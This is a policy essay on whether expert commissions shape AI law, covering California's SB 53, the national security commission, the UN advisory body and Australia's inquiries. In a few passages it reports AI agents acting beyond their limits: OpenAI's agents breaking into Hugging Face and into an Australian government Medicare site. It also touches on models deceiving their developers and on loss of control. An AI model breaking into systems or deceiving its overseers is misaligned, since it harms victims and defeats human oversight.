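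Congress adopted none of those three proposals at the time, so the commission would score badly on a count of major recommendations adopted. Such a count leaves out laws that a commission helped to prevent. Moore, drawing on Wolanin, considers the commission a success because its findings reduced the demand for laws against automation. By 1968 even the main union federation was calling technological change inevitable and usually desirable.

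The report may have had little to do with this. Unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to below 4% in 1966, as tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War increased demand. People who could find work had less reason to worry about automation, whatever the commission said. Its forecast that there would be enough jobs held up well over the following years. Politicians accepted that reassurance but did not adopt most of the help the commission proposed for displaced workers.

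AI now resembles both kinds of case. The Hugging Face attack is a suitable subject for an accident inquiry, which could show whether OpenAI's engineers and managers had missed warnings, as Thiokol's managers had dismissed theirs. The larger fear, that people will lose control of systems that improve themselves, is a forecast. An inquiry into the attack could not determine how likely a much worse event is with the models of 2028.

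The automation commission had decades of statistics on jobs and productivity, and an error in its forecast would have appeared gradually in the unemployment figures, giving Congress time to change course. An AI commission would have far fewer years of data. A false reassurance might also be much harder to correct if the people who fear a sudden loss of control are right, and a false alarm could lead Congress to restrict useful technology.

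Tama's findings suggest that a presidential commission on the Hugging Face attack alone would have a better chance of changing policy than the broad congressional one that Baird proposes. It would follow a crisis, have a narrow task and be quick to appoint. But it would need a president who wanted it, and Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. OpenAI might also respond as NASA did after Challenger and repair what failed, in this case the test environment, without changing the habits that allowed the failure.

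## What commissions on AI have changed so far

California offers the closest test yet of whether an expert panel can shape a law on frontier AI. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill and asked three academics to study the problem. A year later he signed another bill by the same senator, who said it drew on their report.

### From one California bill to the next

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, came from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, describes its main requirements. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the whole system down. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. The bill would have banned releasing any model that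 posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and that it was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He turned to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, had no compulsory powers and worked mainly from published research.

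The group released a draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. CalMatters reported mixed reactions. A technology trade association praised the group's care in reviewing existing law. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who runs a campaign on technology and democracy, thought the group was mostly telling California to wait and see. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, liked the emphasis on disclosure but wanted more detail about what companies should reveal. It also asked the group to encourage outside testing before release and to address the objection that forced disclosure violates the right to free speech.

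The group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June. It added a passage on free speech, criticised rules based only on computing power more strongly, and included new evidence from the companies' own tests. OpenAI, for example, had written in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The group summarised the comments without naming who sent them, so it is hard to say which comments led to changes.

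### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the early internet

The governor had asked for evidence, but the harms that worried people most had not happened, so Bommasani and colleagues studied how governments had handled earlier technologies. For each one, they looked for moments when a different rule could have changed the outcome, using newspapers, articles and official documents from the time as well as later histories.

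The group's first case study was internet security. The engineers who designed the early network expected a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a student released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and compromised between 5% and 10% of connected computers within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix once businesses and the public depended on the network. The group concluded that governments should act while a technology's basic design can still change.

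The group based its argument for disclosure on the history of tobacco and oil companies. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they paid for public statements that emphasised doubt. The first federal warning label, in 1966, was weak, and federal rules blocked stronger action by the states. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, but the industry continued to publicly describe the science as uncertain. The group thought that independent checks on what these companies knew could have led to earlier action. It also cited pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, more briefly, to show that an industry can prosper under regulation.

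This method can show that secrecy has caused harm before, but not how often disclosure rules work, because the group chose cases that illustrated its argument. Some commenters on the draft wanted examples of failed policies. Others said AI companies already published far more about their risks than tobacco companies had. The group replied in the final report that it was not accusing AI developers of the same motives.

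Two less prominent examples may be more useful to anyone drafting a law. Doctors and others often fail to report bad reactions to medicines and vaccines, even where reporting is compulsory. New York City's rule on the use of algorithms in hiring let employers decide whether it applied to them, and few concluded that it did.

### What reached the statute

Without endorsing any bill, the report recommended that developers disclose more, that outsiders check their claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of harm. It also advised legislators to choose thresholds that suited each rule's purpose and to make them easy to change.

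Wiener's new bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. The table compares the report with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and with the stronger version before the Assembly in July. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for members of the Assembly, lists the early September amendments that account for most of the differences between the two versions.

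| What the report recommended | What SB 53 requires | What legislators dropped or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of risks and safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Public reports on the risks of models used inside the company; the state now receives confidential summaries |
| Assessment by independent outsiders, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators | Annual audits from 2030; the law has no protection for independent researchers |
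| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors, even where a company has broken no law | Protection for employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and an anonymous channel inside large companies | Protection for contractors |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Reports to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Several kinds of incident that had caused no death or injury |
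| Thresholds that suit each rule and can change | A threshold of 10^26 calculations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | The attorney general's power to update the definition; a state department now advises the legislature instead |
| Disclosure of where training data comes from and how people use models | A statement of each model's intended uses | Monitoring of actual use; an earlier California law already covers training data |

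Legislators kept most of the disclosure requirements but removed much of the checking, a large departure from the report's motto, "trust but verify". An Assembly committee had added audits in July specifically to carry out the group's advice, delaying them until 2030 because there were so few qualified auditors, but legislators removed them less than two months later. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final bill is stronger in at least one way, because its definition of a catastrophe starts at 50 people killed or seriously hurt instead of 100.

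The narrower definition of an incident could affect what developers have to report. The July text covered any loss of control over a model that damaged property or cost someone money. The final law covers an incident only if it caused death or bodily injury, amounted to a catastrophe, or involved a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. OpenAI would probably have had to report such an attack under the July text, but it is debatable whether the final law would require a report.

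Legislators also ignored some of the group's technical advice when they wrote the law. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against sorting developers by general measures of company size, because a small company can build a dangerous model, and had said that computing power should serve, at most, as a first filter. SB 53 combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted the warning about company size when they asked for changes to the bill. Anthropic quoted the same report in support of the bill, according to the California Legislature. Both sides could cite the report because its principles were broad, and the group had no vote on which principles mattered most.

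Verification came back in September 2026, when Newsom signed the laws described earlier on independent safety checks and AI auditors. An assessment of the report's influence on the day SB 53 passed would have missed these laws, although the Hugging Face attack may have done more than the report to bring them about.

### What the report added

Wiener could write a law on frontier AI without a panel's advice. His SB 1047 already provided for published safety plans, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It also included CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, which reappeared in SB 53 although the panel's report had not proposed one. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the introduction of SB 53 to 7 January, ten weeks before the panel's draft report.

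But the bill changed substantially after the report. The version the state Senate passed 37 to 0 in May dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener had said in March that his office was considering which of the group's recommendations to include, and in July he added the rules on disclosure and incidents. These made the bill more controversial, and when it returned to the Senate in September the vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

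Some of the wording seems to come directly from the report. The report had advised legislators to ask of any threshold how early a developer can tell that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The July bill directed the attorney general to consider almost exactly those points when updating the definition of a large developer. The law's opening findings repeat several of the group's principles nearly word for word, though findings are not binding.

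The bill's supporters went further. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) prints a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors, which says the report "forms the foundation for SB 53" and matches four recommendations from the report to clauses in the bill. The co-sponsors had a good reason to say so, because they needed the signature of the governor who had commissioned the report and had rejected the previous bill.

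The report's main contribution was probably to give Newsom a public reason to accept in 2025 some of what he had refused in 2024, and to give Wiener a good idea of what Newsom would accept. Newsom might have signed a narrower bill anyway, since he had said in his veto message that safety protocols must be adopted. The compromise bill dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous models, its oversight board and its compulsory shutdown controls. The California Legislature described the new bill as "very light-touch". Correspondence between the two offices would show how much of this they had settled before the group reported.

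A legislature can pass a frontier safety bill without waiting for an expert commission, as New York's did with the RAISE Act in June 2025. But the California report may have influenced the final version indirectly, because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53, before signing it that December. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

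The effect on companies is harder to see. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Anthropic had told legislators that it and several competitors already did most of what the bill required. But a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework. It can still weaken the framework, but it must publicly explain any important change within 30 days.

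### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act of August 2018 to advise on how the United States should develop AI for defence and national security. The senior Democrats and Republicans on six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. None was a sitting legislator. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. Other members worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. A privacy group sued to see the commission's records.

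During 2020, the commission sent Congress several batches of recommendations, many with draft legislation that committee staff could put straight into a bill. Several of the recommendations became law in the defence act that Congress passed on 1 January 2021. Two months later, the commission published its final report, which ran to more than 700 pages and included further draft laws.

One early success was a steering committee on emerging technology at the Pentagon, which the act authorised. Few people outside the commission were promoting this specific administrative idea, so the commission probably deserves most of the credit. The same act set up a task force to plan a national computing resource for AI researchers. The commission had recommended such a resource, but universities had been lobbying for one too. Fei-Fei Li, who later helped to lead the California group, was among the main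 campaigners.

The commission urged the government to subsidise semiconductor factories in the United States, and in 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion to support the industry. This is the largest sum linked to the commission's recommendations, but it is the weakest evidence of influence because Congress would very likely have acted without the commission. By then the pandemic had caused a severe shortage of chips, manufacturers had lobbied hard for subsidies, and both parties were worried about relying on Taiwan.

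Congress did not adopt some of the commission's most ambitious proposals. It never created the White House technology council, to be led by the vice president, or the academy to train technical staff for the civil service. The commission also wanted federal spending on AI research outside defence to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schumer and his colleagues took up that figure in their 2024 roadmap, but Congress has not provided anything close to it.

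Former staff are well placed to count the commission's successes, but they have an interest in the result. The executive director and several colleagues moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded in 2021 to continue the commission's work.

The commission's record is little evidence of whether Congress would accept limits on AI companies. Most of its proposals were to give money, staff or authority to agencies that wanted them. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. One of its few proposals for restraint was for the United States to seek a promise from China and Russia that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. Arms-control specialists had also wanted this, and the agreement restrained governments rather than AI developers.

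### The UN advisory body

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society in every region. Carme Artigas, then a Spanish minister responsible for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired it. The body published an interim report that December and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

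The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI made seven recommendations. Two were for a scientific panel that would assess AI regularly and a forum where governments could discuss how to govern it. The others concerned technical standards, training, a global fund, rules on data, and a small AI office at the UN. The body considered proposing an international agency with enforcement powers but decided against it for the time being.

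Days after the final report appeared, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on technology in which they promised to create both the panel and the forum. The negotiators moved quickly because they had been working on the text for months and already had the interim report. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up both institutions by resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would have 40 members and publish a yearly report that was relevant to policy but did not prescribe it. The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, would first meet in Geneva in July 2026.

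The idea of a scientific panel predates the advisory body. In 2018, France and Canada announced plans for an international panel on AI, modeled partly on the climate panel, and Ho and colleagues proposed their Commission on Frontier AI three months before Guterres appointed his advisers. The advisory body's achievement was to get the idea into a negotiation that was about to finish. Without the advisory body, governments might still have agreed to a panel, since several already wanted one, but they would have had less reason to settle on this design.

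The main result of this commission was the scientific panel, which is also advisory. The panel may give poorer countries information they could not gather themselves, if governments leave it free to report what it finds. It cannot inspect a company's models or delay a release. The resolution did not establish the global fund, the data rules or the standards exchange, which would have needed money or closer cooperation from governments.

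### Private commissions in 2026

The Atlantic Council's commission reported in June 2026 on innovation, skills, governance, supply chains, energy and alliances. It argued that the United States would lead in AI only if it pursued all six together and earned the public's trust. Its most concrete proposal was a national AI scorecard, a set of measurements to show officials whether their policies were working. The commission also called for a new approach to working with allies but left open important questions about how countries should share technology and defend one another.

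Six months is too short a time to judge the report's influence. The scorecard would be fairly cheap, and an agency could start one without new legislation. But the commission does not say in its summary which agency should be responsible, so nobody in government has a particular reason to take it up. The members of Congress who served as honorary co-chairs could help by introducing a bill. Much of the other advice, such as treating AI as a single system that needs a comprehensive strategy, is too general to judge whether the government has followed it.

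The American Enterprise Institute, which leans conservative, and the Urban Institute, which is closer to the centre-left, started another private commission in 2026. The Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* names Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House, as co-chairs. The commissioners, who come from business, labour, academia and government, have a year to write practical guides. The guides will cover several possible futures because nobody knows how quickly AI will change employment.

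That commission has not finished its work, so nobody can adopt its recommendations yet. It hopes to influence presidential candidates while they are still writing their programmes, as well as federal and state policy and corporate boardroom decisions. A candidate who promised to carry out its recommendations and won in 2028 would have both the power and a political reason to act. But the commission's subject is jobs, and guides for employers and workers would do little to make frontier models safer.

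### What the successful panels shared

Each of the three official bodies reported to someone able and willing to act. Newsom could sign a bill. Committees had chosen most of the national security commissioners, and those committees included the ones that write the defence act. Guterres could not make governments agree, but they were already negotiating a text and could add his advisers' proposals to it.

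In each case, a bill or international agreement was also already moving toward a decision. Wiener had introduced SB 53 before the California group published its draft, Congress passes a defence act every year, and the UN had set a date for its digital compact. A good sponsor may matter less when no such measure is pending. The House task force on AI had the support of both parties' leaders, but no bill on frontier safety was ready for a vote.

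Three cases are too few to prove that these conditions are necessary, especially since successful commissions are more likely to be remembered. It is also uncertain whether the panels influenced the governments or the other way round. A governor who has already decided to sign a bill may appoint a panel that he expects to support it, and a panel that wants to succeed may recommend only what its sponsor will accept. This could explain why the proposals that were adopted mostly involved disclosure, research, spending or more advice. None of the three bodies persuaded a government to give anyone the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

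The new Congress will have plenty of texts to draw on, but the president will not have asked for advice on how to restrain frontier AI. That request is the part of the California story that would be hardest to repeat. Congress might get round him by using a defence act. President Trump vetoed the defence act that contained the National Security Commission's early proposals, for reasons that had little to do with AI, and Congress overrode him by large majorities. But those proposals had few opponents. If legislators added a power to block AI models to a defence act, they might lose some of the votes needed to override a veto.

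## Can a commission report before its evidence is out of date

South Australia has given its Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence nine months to report, about as long as the California group took. Ten days after the state announced the commission, Australia's federal parliament set up its own AI inquiry. The federal committee sent its first advice to the prime minister within eight weeks, and four weeks later the government announced binding rules for frontier AI. The pace of an inquiry can vary greatly within one country, although these two had different tasks and the federal one was a committee of sitting legislators.

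### The South Australian royal commission

South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas announced the AI royal commission on 10 August 2026, after a trip to the United States where he met OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple. He promised terms of reference within four to six weeks and an international search for three commissioners, according to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). The state's Liberal leader said the plan looked like a "headline on the taxpayers dime". The government expects to spend up to A$3 million, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026).

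Work began on 1 October, and the final report is due by 1 July 2027. The South Australian Department of the Premier and Cabinet (2026) plans public submissions, community forums, surveys and industry roundtables. Iain Ross, who leads the work, is an economist and former Federal Court judge who headed Australia's national workplace tribunal for more than a decade. Kate Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, and has worked with OpenAI. Christopher Manning is a Stanford computer scientist and one of the world's most-cited researchers on how computers process language.

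The terms of reference are broad. The commissioners must consider how AI could raise productivity and improve hospitals and other public services, and how it will affect jobs. They must also advise on how schools and universities should adapt and which state laws and policies would encourage safe use. Wright and Guma (2026), lawyers who described the plan in August, noted that the commission would propose policies for the future rather than examine past conduct as many royal commissions do.

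The exclusions matter more for frontier AI. According to Mondaq, the commission may not examine matters that are mainly the federal government's responsibility, which under its terms include national security, cyber security, critical national infrastructure and copyright. Data centres are also out of scope, although the state had earlier said it would consider AI infrastructure and its use of water and electricity. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore fall largely outside the inquiry, as would most of the dangers that led people elsewhere to ask for a commission.

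Wright and Guma expected the commission's findings to become a blueprint for the national debate. That now looks unlikely on frontier AI, because the federal government plans to put its own bill to parliament months before the commission has to report. The commission could still influence how Australian states use AI in classrooms and hospitals, which the federal bill will probably cover in less detail. South Australia has promised not to delay any state AI rules while the commissioners work.

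### The federal committee

Both houses of the federal parliament created the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. The conservative opposition had proposed it and the Labor government agreed, according to *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026). Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, counted 13 areas for it to cover, including national security, copyright, productivity and the adequacy of existing law. Submissions closed on 14 September and the final report was due on 30 November.

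A petitioner on the campaign site GetUp complained that the public had only 16 working days to respond, and thought it very likely that the two main parties had already decided what the committee would find.

On 12 October the committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and her Liberal deputy, Jonno Duniam, signed a letter of early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. They called for independent experts to audit the leading AI companies from the inside, and for developers to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* adds that any company training a frontier model in Australia would have to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to it.

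The government announced its plans on 10 November. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to keep their models secure during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the existing AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in the committee's letter, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

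The final report followed in late November, with 46 recommendations. It went into more detail on evaluation, proposing that outside evaluators have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Companies that train their models overseas might meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also wanted to stop regulators from using information a company had been required to report to penalise it, though they could still investigate the same events independently (Piper Alderman describes this as an extension of existing protections). The committee was vaguer on other subjects. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* welcomed the idea of sharing AI's profits more widely but found no concrete proposal for doing it.

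None of this is law yet. The government expects to publish more detail by the end of 2026 and to introduce legislation in 2027.

### The committee or the breach

Four weeks from advice to acceptance is very fast, but the committee can't be credited with the whole policy. Albanese had announced mandatory national AI standards in July, before the committee existed. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and a bill would reach parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the new regulator would be included in legislation the government was already writing.

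It is less clear that the July plan included strict duties for frontier developers. Webb and colleagues noted that Albanese had not said who would have to meet the standards. According to the legal scholar Henry Fraser, the safety priorities that ministers published about a week later concerned digital services, privacy, workplaces, consumer protection and automated decisions by government. The government was aware of frontier risks, since an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, had mentioned them as a separate "second horizon" of AI safety.

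In September Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website holding Medicare statistics in June. The committee wrote its letter after that, and officials also carried out a rapid review of the breach for the government. Ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on the day they announced the frontier rules. One recommendation, similar to the committee's, was that the government consider compulsory incident reports with deadlines. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes another of the review's suggestions, a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

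An earlier Australian inquiry offers a rough comparison. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended a dedicated AI law for high-risk uses that would explicitly cover general-purpose models (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). The government had floated such a law itself, but in December 2025 it shelved the planned "guardrails" (Johnson, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, 2025). It did not formally answer the committee until April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). The same party was in power throughout, but by November 2026 an AI agent had broken into an Australian government system, AI companies had become less popular, and the prime minister had already promised legislation.

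The breach therefore probably explains more of the timing than the committee does. The committee's contribution is easiest to see in the duty to allow independent evaluation, which was prominent in its letter but less so in accounts of the review. Its bipartisan membership may matter more in 2027, since the opposition will find it awkward to vote against measures its own members proposed. The instructions the Office of AI gave its drafters before 12 October would show whether the six duties were already in the bill. Without seeing those instructions, nobody outside the government can say how much the letter added.

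### How long other bodies took

The table gives the time from each body's formal creation to its report, rounded to the nearest month, and then the time until a law adopted at least one significant recommendation. A law that followed a report did not necessarily result from it.

| Body and year of creation | Months to final report | Further months to a law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US automation commission, 1964 | 18 | None | Congress adopted none of its three boldest proposals at the time |
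| Woodward commission on land rights, Australia, 1973 | 14 | 32 | Land rights act for the Northern Territory |
| Kemeny commission on Three Mile Island, 1979 | 7 | 8 | Emergency planning requirements |
| Rogers commission on Challenger, 1986 | 4 | None | Changes at NASA, no major safety law |
| Markle task force, 2002 | 7 | 26 | Intelligence reform act |
| 9/11 Commission, 2002 | 20 | 5 | Intelligence reform act |
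| Deepwater Horizon commission, 2010 | 8 | 18 | Penalties directed to restoring the Gulf |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2018 | 19 | 10 | About 25 recommendations in a defence act |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018 | 31 | 2 months before the report | Early recommendations in the same defence act |
| UN advisory body on AI, 2023 | 11 | 11 | A General Assembly resolution, which is not a law |
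| California working group, 2024 | 9 | 3 | SB 53 |
| South Australian royal commission, 2026 | 9, if on time | Not yet known | Report due by 1 July 2027 |
| *Committees of legislators* | | | |
| US House task force on AI, 2024 | 10 | None so far | No law on frontier AI |
| Australian Senate committee on AI, 2024 | 8 | None so far | Government shelved its guardrails |
| Australian joint committee on AI, 2026 | 3 | None so far | Bill expected in 2027 |

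Nine months is fairly quick for a commission, as six of the eleven expert bodies that have finished took longer. The wait for a law after the final report was often just as long, with a median of ten months for the seven bodies whose final report preceded a national or state law. That median covers only the more favorable cases, because it excludes reports that led to no law.

The fastest reports had the narrowest subjects or the least new evidence to collect. The Rogers commission investigated one accident at one agency. The Australian joint committee covered a very broad field in three months, but it relied on a short round of submissions and left most of the technical detail to the government.

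### What nine months means for AI

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every four months, it will double 2.25 times during a nine-month inquiry, growing to nearly five times what it was at the start. If models could do a day's programming work when the commissioners started, they could do almost a week's by the time the commissioners reported.

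Adding the median ten-month wait for a law brings the total to 19 months, or 4.75 doublings. Task length would then grow about 27-fold between the first hearing and the vote.

The four-month doubling time is uncertain. Anthropic used it in *When AI builds itself* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure, 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. But METR's table in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about six and a half months since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Over nine months, the length of tasks that models can complete would multiply by about 2.6 at the slower rate and by more than eight at the faster one. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, which suggests that 89 days was too short. By May 2026 it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had reached that point, so the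 current trend at the frontier is partly guesswork. Growth could also slow if developers run short of money, chips or electricity.

Danger and usefulness do not rise in proportion to task length either. A model that can finish software tasks five times as long is not therefore five times as likely to help someone build a weapon, or five times as helpful to a nurse. The arithmetic is best taken as a warning about one kind of evidence, statements about what AI systems can and cannot do.

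### Findings that last

If the South Australian commissioners hear in November that AI can write a good lesson plan but marks essays badly, that could be wrong by the following July. A finding that no one in the education department is responsible for checking AI products before schools buy them will not become obsolete when models improve. The same is true of findings about gaps in liability, such as uncertainty over who must compensate a patient when a hospital's AI system makes a mistake.

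In the Australian frontier rules, too, the duties to allow evaluation and report incidents should still make sense for models far more capable than today's. But most of the details that Piper Alderman lists as undecided by the government could age quickly, such as whether to define a frontier company by computing power, capability or revenue, what counts as a serious risk, and how soon a company must report. A committee with three months was probably right to leave these open, although a duty has little force until someone defines which companies it covers.

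Even findings about institutions can go out of date. A law that assumes a human employee decides what an AI system does may become hard to apply once agents act for days without instructions. Independent evaluation also assumes that evaluators can understand what they are testing. These assumptions will probably last longer than a test score, but a commission should state them so that readers can tell when they no longer hold.

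A commission could also study laws, budgets and responsibilities first and leave the question of what the models can do until last. On the four-month trend, evidence about capabilities that it takes in its first week will be 2.25 doublings old when it reports nine months later, while evidence it takes three months before the end will be less than one doubling old.

### Interim reports and short mandates

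A commission can publish its firmest conclusions early. The joint committee's October letter served as an interim report and reached ministers while they were still preparing a bill. The National Security Commission on AI similarly sent draft legislation to Congress in batches. South Australia's commissioners could publish a paper on state responsibilities before the federal bill arrives, without waiting for July.

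Commissioners who give early advice in public may be reluctant to change their minds when better evidence comes in. Early advice is also of little use unless the government is willing to act on it. The Australian Senate committee published an interim report in October 2024, a month before its final one, but the government still shelved its proposed guardrails.

A commission with a shorter mandate has to cover fewer subjects. Three commissioners with A$3 million could probably report thoroughly on AI in South Australia's schools within four months, but they could not cover hospitals, employment and business regulation as thoroughly in the same time. A government that wants both speed and breadth could appoint the commission for longer and set a separate deadline for each subject, but the commission would then be close to a standing body.

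### Standing bodies

The British government set up the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution as a standing body in 1970. Its members were part-time and mostly academics, and they had a small staff. The commission chose most of its own subjects and published 33 reports before it closed in 2011.

Although the commission was permanent, a major study could easily take two years. Permanence helped because the commission could be ready when an opportunity came, and it was still there to see through recommendations that took years to become law. In April 1983 it called for an end to lead in petrol, and ministers accepted the advice on the day it was published. However, a strong public campaign had prepared the way, and leaded petrol stayed on general sale until the end of 1999. In 1985 the commission proposed that everyone who produces or handles waste should have a legal duty to see that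 it is disposed of safely. Parliament created that duty in 1990, and it is still in force.

One part of a recommendation can go out of date while another remains in use. In a report from June 2000, the commission advised Britain to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050. The government adopted that goal in 2003, but Parliament set the target at 80% in the Climate Change Act of 2008, because the science had become more alarming, and changed it to net zero in 2019. The 60% figure was replaced after eight years, but every revision has kept a national target for 2050.

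Susan Owens, a geographer who had served on the commission, found in *Knowledge, Policy, and Expertise* (2015) that much of its influence came gradually, through changes in how officials thought about pollution. Gradual influence is useful when a body advises on slow problems, but it would be a serious weakness for AI if the models changed several times before officials' thinking did. A standing body can also be closed when its sponsor no longer wants it, as the coalition government of 2010 did with the commission to save money, saying that it could get expert advice elsewhere.

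The International AI Safety Report is a newer standing effort and much faster. Governments commissioned it at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 100 experts assess the published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but they do not recommend policies. They published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

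The first full report was partly out of date before it appeared. The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced results from o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on several difficult tests of reasoning and programming. Bengio added a note to the front saying that the risks might be greater than the text suggested.

In October 2025 the experts began publishing shorter "key updates" between the full reports, explaining that AI was moving too quickly for an annual report. The first covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and another in November covered safeguards. On the four-month trend, task length would double three times between annual reports, an eightfold increase. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which is to publish once a year, will have the same problem unless it also issues updates.

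Short updates give experts less time to check each other's work, and many of the newest results come from the companies that built the models. Even so, short updates would suit a temporary commission well. South Australia's commissioners could rely on the latest update for an account of what AI can do and spend their nine months on the state's own laws and services, which no international panel will study.

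In Australia, the joint committee recommended a different kind of standing body, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, which could reopen a question without waiting for a new inquiry. The planned duty to respond to updated standards would also help, because the regulator could change a technical requirement without returning to parliament each time. How much freedom the regulator has will depend on the drafting.

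## Can a commission get evidence from AI companies and public agencies

A commission can report on time and still miss the most important evidence, because the records that would show how dangerous a model is and what its developer knew are mostly private. Without those records, the commission can read the test scores a developer publishes and try the models it releases, as anyone can.

| Evidence | What a panel could learn from it | Who holds it |
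|---|---|---|
| Internal test results | Whether the developer's public summary leaves out bad results | The developer, and any institute that ran its own tests |
| Incident records, including logs of what agents did | What happened, when staff noticed and whom they told | The developer, and the victim if it noticed |
| Models before release, including versions without safeguards | What a system can do when nothing makes it refuse | The developer |
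| Staff testimony and internal messages | Whether managers heard warnings and overruled them | The developer, and its current and former employees |
| Records of how government uses AI | Which decisions depend on it and who checks them | Public agencies and their suppliers |

Even with a legal right to these records, a commission would need someone to search them. In October 2026 OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for cases in which its agents had done things nobody intended, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. South Australia's entire budget for its AI royal commission would pay for about four days of that work. A panel therefore has to ask for specific records, and it usually has to trust the company to find them.

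### What a royal commission can demand

South Australia's AI commissioners have legal powers that the Californian, UN and national security panels on AI lacked. Under the *Royal Commissions Act 1917*, they can summon anyone they think fit and question witnesses on oath. They can demand and copy documents and computer records, and enter any building to inspect what is inside. They can also hear evidence in private and forbid its publication, so a developer could give them test results that might help an attacker if published.

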